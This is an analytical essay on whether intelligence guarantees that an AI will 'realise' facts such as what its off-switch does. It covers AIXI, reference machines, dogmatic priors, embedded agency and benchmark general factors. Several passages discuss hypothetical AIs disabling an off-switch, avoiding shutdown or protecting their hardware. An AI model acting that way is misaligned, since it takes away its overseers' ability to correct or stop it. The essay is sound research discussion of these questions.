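AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives more weight to the simpler ones, as the score does. After each action, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted its observations well. It then considers every possible plan, including what to do after anything it might see, and averages each plan's expected reward over all the hypotheses, using their current weights. It takes the first step of the plan with the highest average and repeats the process.

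For example, suppose that AIXI can pull either of two levers and has only three hypotheses. "The left lever always gives the reward" has a 2-bit program, "the right lever always gives the reward" has a 3-bit program, and "the levers alternate, starting with the left" has a 4-bit program. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. AIXI pulls the left lever, because two of the three hypotheses predict a reward there, and gets one. This rules out the hypothesis that the right lever always gives the reward. The weights of the other two are still in the ratio four to one, so AIXI is now 80% confident that the left lever always gives the reward, and pulls it again. If it gets nothing this time, it will know that the levers alternate.

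Before AIXI has observed anything, the weighted average it maximises is the Legg–Hutter score itself, so no agent can score higher. Genewein and colleagues note that other agents can still earn more in some environments. Hutter argued in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI is a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, although he called it a definition rather than an algorithm. No computer can run AIXI, because finding the exact weights would require knowing which programs run forever without producing anything more.

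AIXI satisfies the assumptions about ability and attention roughly as fully as anything could. It reconsiders every hypothesis at every step, so it can't fail to connect two facts in the way that the traveller whose passport is about to expire does. If AIXI doesn't realise something, the reason must be something other than a lack of ability or attention.

### Which machine defines "simple"?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a "reference machine", roughly a choice of programming language, to determine which environments are simple. The choice of machine can change how the formula ranks the same agents.

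Suppose there are only two environments, a quiet one where nobody interrupts the agent and a supervised one where operators halt its work whenever it ignores a warning light. Agent A never looks at the light, and earns a reward of 0.9 in the quiet environment but 0.2 in the supervised one. Agent B keeps checking the light, which slows it down, so it earns 0.4 in the quiet environment and 0.8 in the supervised one. On the first machine, the quiet environment has a 1-bit program and the supervised one has a 3-bit program, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On the second machine, the lengths are swapped.

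| | Agent A (ignores the light) | Agent B (checks the light) |
|---|---|---|
| First machine | 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/8 = **0.475** | 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/8 = **0.300** |
| Second machine | 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = **0.213** | 0.4 × 1/8 + 0.8 × 1/2 = **0.450** |

The two agents have swapped places in the ranking by intelligence, though neither has changed. The choice of programming language determines whether the agent that pays attention to its operators is the more intelligent one.

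*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that such effects need not average out in the real score, even though that score covers infinitely many environments. The paper describes a reference machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to a single environment, in which the agent's first action earns it either the maximum reward forever or nothing forever. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on that one action.

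AIXI also needs a reference machine to weight its hypotheses, so there is a different AIXI for each machine. Each is the most intelligent agent only by the standard of its own machine. Leike and Hutter showed that for any AIXI there is another machine on which it scores almost zero while some other agents score almost one. Conversely, for any policy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, there is a machine on which the policy comes arbitrarily close to the top score.

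They also proved that an agent can score very well without any reasoning. Agents normally discount rewards, counting them for less the later they arrive. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, the steps after the first 100 carry less than 0.003% of the total weight. An agent that looked up AIXI's first 100 moves in a stored table, and then repeated a single action forever, would therefore score almost exactly as well as AIXI without realising anything. Such a table exists, although nobody knows how to write it out.

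### An agent that never learns better

A bad choice of machine matters much less for an AI that only makes predictions. AIXI makes its predictions using Solomonoff induction. When this method predicts a sequence generated by a program, the number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the program's length. Changing the machine changes this limit only by a constant. The predictor keeps receiving data whatever it believes, so it eventually corrects its mistakes.

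However, an agent's beliefs influence what it does and therefore which data it sees. Leike and Hutter used this to construct a "dogmatic prior", where a prior is the set of weights an agent starts with. They pick any policy that a computer could carry out and give a very large weight to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but that the agent will never get any reward again if it departs from it.

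Suppose AIXI runs the warehouses, and the policy is to keep dispatching parcels and never open the control-room door. The dogmatic hypothesis starts with ten times as much weight as all the others combined. While the door stays shut, it makes exactly the same predictions as they do, so no observation can change that ratio. Opening the door would be worth nothing if the dogmatic hypothesis is true, and at most 1 if it is false. AIXI assigns a 1 in 11 probability to its being false, so it values opening the door at no more than about 0.09. As long as AIXI expects more reward than that from dispatching parcels, it will leave the door shut and never find out that there is an off-switch behind the door.

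AIXI can do very badly because of this. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which an agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If the dogma requires a policy that gets only every third digit right, AIXI earns a third of the points, while an agent that guesses at random earns half. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it never takes the actions that would show that the dogma is wrong.

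The proof works for any computable policy, so it counts equally against hopeful and fearful predictions. A dogmatic AIXI might leave its off-switch alone forever, or it might disable the switch at the first opportunity and never discover that cooperating with the engineers would have earned more reward. Either agent would be maximally intelligent as measured using the universal Turing machine that defines its prior.

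Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. But there is no accepted definition of a natural machine, so it is hard to rule these out on the grounds that nobody would use them. One obvious definition requires that a short program can translate between the machine and some standard one. For a dogmatic machine under which AIXI stops following a policy only when it expects to earn less than 0.01 from it, translating in one direction takes at most 7 extra bits. Translating in the other direction takes a longer program, because the program has to describe the policy. The definition also assumes that we have already chosen the standard machine.

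Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist who works on AIXI, gives a better defence in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*. He thinks we should regard the choice of machine as a way of giving AIXI some knowledge in advance. An agent that declines to explore when it expects disaster is behaving reasonably given what it believes, and people can correct its mistakes by showing it suitable data. This seems right. But then AIXI learns what is behind the door because somebody shows it, so we can't predict from its intelligence alone that it will learn this.

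Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than it thinks worthwhile. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. To achieve this, it has to take actions that it believes will probably lose it a lot of reward or be very dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into an inescapable trap, because even the best action available there gets very little reward. This is therefore a bad way to get an agent to find out what its off-switch does without being told.

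### Why AIXI can't see itself in the world

Even with a sensible prior, AIXI doesn't treat itself as part of the world, and this directly affects the off-switch prediction. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the screen and presses buttons. He may be uncertain which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. The paper's other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same materials as everything else in it, so things in the world can alter or destroy her.

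AIXI is like Alexei for two reasons. First, all of its hypotheses are worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI, so none of those worlds contains AIXI. Second, every hypothesis treats AIXI's actions as input from outside the world, like button presses, so none describes a world in which a physical object produces them. AIXI could learn everything about a particular computer and still be unable to represent the idea that its own decisions come from that computer.

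Critics call this the anvil problem, because an AI built along these lines might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. This would be a strange mistake for the most intelligent agent possible. AIXI could make it despite its reasoning power, because it considers every hypothesis it has, but the true one is not among them.

Still, AIXI can represent something quite like its own death. Some of its hypotheses are programs that stop producing observations. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the probability that AIXI gives to this as its estimate of its chance of dying, and proves that for this kind of agent, death is equivalent to entering a state with zero reward forever. If AIXI had evidence that pressing a red button would end its observations, it could avoid the button without thinking of itself as a machine.

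Whether it would want to avoid the button depends on how its designers set the rewards. Death counts as a reward of 0, so it is as bad as the worst possible life if rewards run from 0 to 1, and as good as the best possible life if the designers subtract 1 from every reward. The same paper proves that in the second case, an agent that knows its environment will seek death. Anyone who predicts that an intelligent agent will realise that it must stay alive is therefore making an assumption about its goals.

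Wyeth argues that AIXI could also learn to protect its hardware. If something tampers with its computer and AIXI notices that its arms are not doing what it chose, it can infer that events in the world affect how well its choices are carried out. That would give it a reason to fear the anvil, much as Alexei would fear a damaged controller cable. Wyeth adds that people believed for thousands of years that their minds were separate from their bodies, yet most of them managed to stay alive. He suggests that evolution dealt with the problem by other means, such as pain.

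The comparison with people is good, but it supports only the conclusion that an agent can learn to avoid harm, not that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it can be destroyed. A child can avoid fire because it hurts without having worked out that her mind depends on her body. To learn in this way, AIXI also has to experience some harmless tampering before any fatal tampering, just as the child has to survive her first burn.

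### Attempts at repair

Several researchers have tried to formalise AIXI-like agents that are part of the world they model. This is difficult because such an agent has to model its own modelling, which is circular. For example, if a program queries a supposedly infallible predictor about whether the program will output 1, and then does the opposite of what was predicted, any answer the predictor gives will be wrong.

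One solution is an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It says whether a program's chance of outputting 1 is above or below some threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. It must answer correctly unless the chance is exactly at the threshold, in which case it may answer at random. If the contrary program asks whether its chance of outputting 1 is above one half, the oracle can answer by flipping a fair coin. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so a random answer is allowed.

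An AIXI that has access to a reflective oracle can consider worlds that contain other agents like itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. A known procedure produces better and better approximations of a suitable oracle, though nobody can tell how close it has come at any given time. The main limitation, which the paper describes as serious, is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

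Wyeth and Hutter also studied a more direct fix, joint AIXI, which tries to predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence. They tested it on a trivial world in which the agent's reward always equals its last action, so choosing 1 earns 1 and choosing 0 earns 0. A person would see this rule almost immediately, but for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident of it.

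This is less damaging than it sounds, because no program could generate such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. They also found that rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any computable world without randomness. Still, the result shows that an extremely general predictor can miss a pattern that is obvious to us, and that whether it does can depend on a technical detail that we wouldn't think of as part of its intelligence.

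*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) extends the positive results to sequences that follow a rule in some places and are arbitrary in others, for instance when every second digit repeats the one before it. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule, but a predictor with a reflective oracle always learns it, because it can consider the hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and uses the predictor's own usual forecasts everywhere else. An ordinary predictor can't consider that hypothesis because it can't model its own forecasts. In this case, modelling itself lets the predictor learn something about the rest of the world.

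*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt. Its agents consider hypotheses about whole "universes" that include the agent itself, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some predictor can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. If the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge on the truth. An agent can also consider hypotheses in which it stops acting at some point, which one can interpret as its death.

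These agents can recognise that others think as they do, which matters for the prediction that an AI will realise that cooperation is in its interest. Suppose that two identical copies of an AI play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. According to classical game theory, each copy should betray the other. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe treat their own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, so they cooperate. The two approaches give different answers about what is rational even when both players know all the facts. Whether an agent concludes that cooperation is in its interest may therefore depend on which decision theory its designers gave it, and more intelligence would not necessarily change that conclusion.

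The repairs show that an ideal agent can model itself as part of the world, but they give much weaker grounds for saying that it will realise a particular fact in time. The guarantee that Meulemans and colleagues rely on limits the total error in an agent's predictions over its whole life, and the limit is higher for more complicated universes. If the shortest description of the universe is 500 bits long, the agent may make many mistakes before it gets things right. The limit doesn't restrict which mistakes these are, so one of them could be about the anvil.

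An agent can also know too much about itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for a proof about how much it would get from each choice, and takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that this is better. In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. So if the program takes the $5, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true only because it doesn't take the $10. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that the program can prove this statement, and it takes the $5 because of that proof.

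With only a short time to search, the program would not find this proof and would take the $10. With enough time, it always takes the $5. This is a clear case of more reasoning making an agent's decision worse, even though the agent has full access to the facts about itself. The flaw is in one simple design, and the example doesn't show that able agents generally share it.

### From the ideal to systems that people can build

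Genewein and colleagues defend AIXI as the best available account of the upper end of machine intelligence. Its guarantees cover a far wider range of environments than most theories of machine learning allow, including ones that change over time and contain other computable agents. Programs can approximate AIXI, and do so better with more computing power. But the simplest approximations need rapidly increasing computing power for modest gains, so they are not a practical way to build a useful AI.

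Genewein and colleagues also see a resemblance between AIXI and current AI. A language model learns to predict a huge and varied body of text, and can be seen as a rough approximation of AIXI's universal predictor. Developers then add planning and decision-making, which AIXI also combines with its predictor. Genewein and colleagues think this resemblance gives some support to the idea that current methods could lead to superintelligence, but call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive.

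They also note that AIXI is incomputable, that it can't consider itself part of its environment, and that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. They suggest that the last problem could be addressed by choosing a more suitable reference machine or by training a system on as much interesting data as possible.

AIXI's blind spot is not good evidence that real systems will have it. The blind spot arises partly because AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable worlds. Any system people build is computable, so it doesn't face this obstacle. Meulemans and colleagues point out that current language models already predict actions and observations together, as their embedded agents do. Unlike AIXI, a real system has to be much smaller than the world it models. Its picture of itself and everything else will therefore be incomplete, but it can still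 learn that computers have off-switches.

Comparisons between AIXI and a trained language model can also mislead, because AIXI starts out knowing nothing about our world. Genewein and colleagues say that the fair comparison is with an AIXI given the same training data. That AIXI would predict very well what people write about computers and off-switches, but it would have no hypothesis in which its own choices come from one of those computers. A much weaker system that can represent its own choices as coming from a computer might therefore realise something that AIXI could not.

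AIXI shows that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will realise X, at least if the Legg–Hutter score measures intelligence. AIXI has the maximum score and unlimited time to think, but it can still lack the evidence or the hypothesis it needs. Someone who predicts that a real AI will realise X can reply that real systems have both. That may well be true, but it depends on their training and design, so we would need to check it for each system.

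Real systems also face limits that do not apply to AIXI. These are the reasons that Genewein and colleagues give for denying that a superintelligence would be all-knowing or all-powerful:

- **Physics:** Signals can't travel faster than light, erasing information takes energy, and a finite region with finite energy can hold only so much information.
- **Time:** If an AI can't simulate a process accurately enough, it has to wait for the process to happen. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however fast the AI thinks.
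- **Materials:** Building things takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to make.
- **Ignorance:** Measurements have finite precision, so some events are unpredictable.
- **Computation:** Some problems may take too long to solve exactly, although approximate solutions often work well in practice.
- **Logic:** No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever finish.

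These limits mean we can't assume that a superintelligence would know everything. However well an AI reasons, what it can know still depends on the evidence it can access. For example, if people's reactions to a new policy depend on details that nobody has measured, a superintelligence can't predict those reactions by reasoning alone.

But Genewein and colleagues warn that we can't infer much from the limits about whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. The same is true of most predictions about what it would realise. To work out what the switch in the control room does, a warehouse AI needs a floor plan that shows the switch, or an engineer who mentions it. It doesn't have to approach any limit of physics or logic.

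## Is intelligence one quantity of which there can be enough?

A person can be tall enough to reach a shelf because height is a single quantity and reaching the shelf depends on it. When we call an AI "sufficiently intelligent to realise X", we likewise assume that agents can be ordered from less to more intelligent, and that those above some point in the order realise X. The Legg–Hutter score orders agents, but the order depends on the reference machine, and nobody can calculate the score of a real AI, so for real systems we have to look at how their abilities vary.

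### The case against a single scale

Many accounts of AI progress describe a ladder, with narrow systems such as chess programs at the bottom, human-level AI in the middle and superintelligence at the top. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls this the linear model of intelligence and argues that we should abandon it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are many possible goals and environments, and an agent may do well in some and badly in others. To measure intelligence as one number, we would have to list the types of task, decide how much each one counts, and add up the results. They argue that no list or set of weights is the right one. If one reasonable method gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally reasonable method will give it a very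 different number.

The weights can also change the order. Suppose we score three imaginary AI systems out of 100 on proving theorems and on predicting what people will do:

| | Proving theorems | Predicting people | Average | Average if predicting people counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| System B | 50 | 60 | 55 | 57 |
| System C | 95 | 70 | 83 | 78 |

Whether A is more intelligent than B depends on how we weight the tasks, but C is more intelligent than both under any weighting because it is better at each task.

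Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that using people as the standard doesn't solve the problem. People learn languages easily but are slow at arithmetic and poor at abstract logic, so a human standard favours whatever humans do well. It also leaves unclear whether to count skills such as seeing, grasping objects and responding to emotions, which take a lot of processing but have little obvious connection with solving verbal puzzles.

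Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some things with failures that few people would ever make. For example, a change to a photograph that is too slight for people to see can make an image classifier mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to our own optical illusions, citing experiments in which classifiers were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see. Some critics instead conclude that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that one success, such as a high score on an IQ test, doesn't show that it has broad abilities. By the same reasoning, we can't infer whether an AI will notice its off-switch from its ability to prove theorems or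 its mistakes in counting the letters in a word.

Their argument is weaker on how much information a single scale would lose. They say it would lose a huge amount *to the extent that* different abilities are only weakly correlated, so we need to know how strong the correlations are. If all abilities rose and fell together, almost any set of weights would rank systems in the same order, and the arbitrary choice of weights would hardly matter.

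### LeCun, Hassabis and the no-free-lunch theorems

The AI researcher Yann LeCun went further than Chilson and Schwitzgebel, saying on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which we play badly compared with machines because we can't keep enough possible continuations in memory.

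Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", because he thinks they and large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

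The limit that Hassabis accepted comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They consider a finite set of options, each of which has one of finitely many values. A function f says which option has which value. A search algorithm examines the options one at a time, never the same one twice, and can use the values it has already seen to decide where to look next. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of steps m and any sequence of values d, the first theorem states that:

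Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over all possible functions f

If we count every possible function equally, each sequence of results is as likely with one algorithm as with the other. Any measure of success that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for both. A second theorem extends this to functions that change during the search, if we average over all the ways they could change.

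Suppose a warehouse robot faces three shelves, each either empty or holding a parcel, which makes eight possible arrangements. The robot may check two shelves, and it succeeds if it finds at least one parcel. If it always checks the first and second shelves, it succeeds in six of the eight arrangements. A rule that sounds cleverer, such as checking the first shelf and using the result to choose between the other two, also succeeds in six.

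The two rules tie only because we counted all eight arrangements equally. If the staff always fill or empty the first two shelves together, only four arrangements are possible. Checking the first and second shelves succeeds in two of them, while checking the first and third succeeds in three. A robot that learns how the staff work can then do better than one that doesn't.

Almost all the functions that Wolpert and Macready average over are as patternless as a list of random numbers, whereas the problems that people and machines face in practice are full of patterns. Their theorems rule out an agent that beats every other agent on average when all functions count equally, but not an agent that is better than people at nearly everything people do. If they ruled out the latter, they would also show that an engineer is no better at solving problems than someone who guesses.

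Hassabis's point about learning anything computable doesn't settle the question either. A laptop can run any program given enough time and memory, but we can't infer from that how intelligent it is. Nor can we infer from what a system could eventually learn whether it will work out what its off-switch does before its engineers finish testing it. LeCun and Hassabis agree that people are specialised compared with all possible problem-solvers. Whether "general" still describes us well depends on how strongly being good at one thing correlates with being good at others, and test scores provide some evidence about that.

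### What a general factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of tests, where 0 means no linear relationship between two sets of scores and 1 means a perfect positive one. These correlations are a problem for Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner for the claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people.

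Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities that could account for such correlations. In the simplest version, each person has one hidden number, called the factor. A person's score on a test is this number multiplied by the test's "loading", plus a remainder unrelated to the other tests. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test has a loading of 0.7, the two should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. A computer finds the loadings whose products best match the measured correlations. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for, which here is 64% for vocabulary and 49% for arithmetic.

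The general factor in human test scores, which psychologists call *g*, usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation. Many studies of AI use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. This method doesn't separate variation the tests share from variation specific to each test, so its percentages are not strictly comparable with those for *g*.

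A general factor need not be a single property of the brain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a cause, such as a more efficient brain. Correlations between test scores establish only the summary, because scores would also correlate if each test drew on a different but overlapping mixture of many small abilities, or if abilities helped one another develop. This matters for the phrase "sufficiently intelligent" because increasing a common cause would improve everything that depends on it, while a summary can rise even if a given ability does not improve.

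### How strongly AI test scores go together

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of subjects such as arithmetic, history and medicine. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Both figures are higher than in people. This may be partly because the tests were long, and therefore very reliable, and partly because they were fairly similar and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, but that analysis failed and they found only one, which combined reading with specialist knowledge.

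Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on the same scale. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Their formula for a model's score on a test is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns α(C − D) into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 12%.

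Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. For tests with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average, even though it describes each model with a single number. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a test that involves images. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe what an AI can do.

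Part of the agreement between tests comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different tests, but noted that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Krakauer tried to remove this effect from the scores of 19 models on five tests by measuring how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. Newer models are better partly because they are more capable in general, so this adjustment also removes some of what we want to measure.

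Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed July 2026 scores for 96 model configurations that had taken all 12 tests and found that a single component captured 79% of the variation. Zhu also checked whether an overall score can predict results on a test that it leaves out. An average of the other 11 tests accounted for 77% of the variation in scores on tests of professional work and tool use, and a profile with three factors accounted for 81%. This is better evidence than correlations alone that a general score helps predict an ability it didn't measure. However, the 11 tests included others of professional work, so the average never left that ability out entirely.

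Some results fit a single scale less well. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that needed three factors. The largest, comprehension, accounted for only 33% of the variation the tests shared. Krakauer found that the first component's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released since September 2024, when developers began to specialise in models that reason at length. But the later group contains only four models, so the drop could easily be chance.

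A single number summarises AI test scores quite well, probably better than it summarises people's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that the weights behind such a number are arbitrary, but for today's language models and the usual tests, the choice of weights affects the rankings less than one might expect.

### Why a high score doesn't guarantee an untested ability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) offers two explanations of why so much of the variation in benchmark scores lies along one dimension. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

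The same data provide weak evidence for the contingent world. The general component captured about half of the variation, and the analysis also found a smaller component of borderline significance. Models that scored highly on this smaller component were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Stronger evidence is that developers spend heavily on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to do if one kind of training improved everything.

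Customers don't pay for an AI's ability to notice its own off-switch. In the contingent world, we would have no reason to expect this ability to keep improving with the others just because it had done so until now. It might still improve because it depends on planning and general knowledge, which customers do want, but that argument doesn't require a general factor.

Even in the deep world, a strong correlation doesn't mean that the best models succeed. Suppose five models detect their off-switch in 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of trials, and their mathematics scores rise in the same order by equal steps. The correlation is perfect, yet the model with the highest mathematics score misses its off-switch in 95% of trials.

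Correlations also leave room for exceptions. We can score models the way IQ tests do, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If two tests correlate at 0.73 and the scores follow a bell curve, models that score 130 on the first test will average about 122 on the second, but about a quarter of them will score below 115. A correlation of this size is useful to a forecaster comparing hundreds of models, but much less so to an engineer who needs to know what one model will do.

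Benchmark scores are also weak evidence about a model's attention and its access to information, because the people who set a test ask the questions and usually supply the information needed to answer them. A model could therefore excel at every test in these studies and still not notice its off-switch unless prompted.

### Uneven abilities in late 2026

AI systems have jagged abilities, meaning they are superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others. They can also become good at a hard task very quickly. Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that by October 2026 the leading models won more than nine in ten games of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, at its base difficulty, while the leading models of half a year earlier had struggled to win.

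In one test, AI agents did much worse than human researchers at inventing a training technique. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked the agents to invent one as good as a technique in a new paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could run experiments, and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

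These results don't necessarily describe a single system's abilities, because the models that did best at the game may not be the ones that tried to invent a technique. A game also has fixed rules and a clear way to win, whereas a researcher has to decide what is worth trying. But the contrast should still make us cautious about inferring that an AI able to plan its way through a difficult strategy game can also make a modest advance in machine learning.

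Another example involves only one model. In October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general capability index, according to Mantell and Stewart. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published that month, reports the model's results on tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye marked its work by the standards they expect of people, and it scored 65% on average.

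GPT-6 Astra was nevertheless joint best among the models that Hong and colleagues tested. Its abilities are uneven compared with a person's, but its rank among AI models was the same on both measures. So a strong general factor is compatible with very uneven abilities, because the factor describes how models differ from one another, not how they compare with people. We might use an index to predict which of two models is more likely to notice an off-switch, but we can't use it to infer that a model will notice one because a person with similar mathematical ability would.

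### Does vagueness make superintelligence impossible?

These points don't show that nothing could be more intelligent than people. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies that inference by "proving" that no machine can be larger than a human. One of its arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Any machine will supposedly be larger than us by some of these measures and smaller by others, so it makes no sense to predict that machines will become larger than people.

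The argument sounds reasonable for a lamp post, which is taller than a person but much thinner, but it is absurd for a cargo ship, which is larger by every measure anyone would use. Similarly, we didn't need to agree on weights to see that System C was better than Systems A and B.

Another of the parody's arguments is that people are "universally" large, since they can always stand on a chair or on one another's shoulders. This makes fun of the idea that machines can't surpass us because we could in principle think anything they could. Even if we could, a machine that does in a day what would take us a thousand years has surpassed us in any sense that matters for safety.

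The parody shows that a vague concept doesn't make superintelligence impossible, but not that anyone will build one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't claim that it is impossible, but they think AI is much more likely to surpass us in many ways while keeping some weaknesses, because its architecture is so different from ours. Their view is compatible with Bostrom's definition, which requires a superintelligence to outdo people in *virtually* all domains. A system could meet that definition and still be weak in a few domains, and a prediction that it will realise X would be wrong if X fell in one of those domains.

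The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a subtler objection in a talk on AI risk. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* calls it the "argument from wooly definitions". The objection is to arguments that claim A implies B and B implies C, when both claims seem obvious only because B means something different in each. It then doesn't follow that A implies C.

MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, replied that vague terms are not necessarily ambiguous, and that the main argument for concern survives without the phrase "general intelligence". MIRI's argument is that whatever makes people better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines must have evolved to solve quite different problems, so some problem-solving abilities are useful very widely. These abilities also help with strategy and technology, which help to win conflicts, and machines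 may come to surpass us in them. Each step can be disputed, but none requires an exact scale of intelligence or uses a word in two senses.

This is a good defence of the claim that AI could be dangerous, but it doesn't protect every "will realise" prediction from Cegłowski's objection. Suppose someone argues that companies will soon build a superintelligence, because AI is overtaking people at mathematics and programming. They then argue that the superintelligence will see that its goals are immoral, because it surpasses us in every kind of insight. The word "superintelligence" has changed its meaning between the two steps. If we replace it with "a system that is better than people at mathematics and programming", the second step no longer looks obvious.

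### What a threshold would require

We can say that a system is better than people at everything relevant without using a single scale, because we can compare them on each skill separately and don't need to combine the results. If the engineers in a control room can work out what a switch does, and an AI has the same evidence and is better at every skill they used, then the AI can work it out too.

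A threshold of intelligence for realising something requires a scale, and evidence that the realisation depends on a model's position on that scale. In principle, researchers could look for this evidence by treating "notices the off-switch without prompting" as another test in the formula that Ho and colleagues use. They would put many models in situations where the models could notice a switch, and estimate the test's difficulty and slope from how often each model noticed it.

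Whether there is anything worth calling a threshold depends on the slope. To go from noticing the switch half the time to noticing it 95% of the time, a model needs about 0.3 more units of capability if the slope is 10, and about 2.9 more if the slope is 1. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units per year. At that rate, the improvement would take about six months with the steep slope and more than five years with the shallow one. If the slope is steep, we could reasonably call the models after the improvement "sufficiently intelligent". If it is shallow, several generations of models would notice the switch only some of the time.

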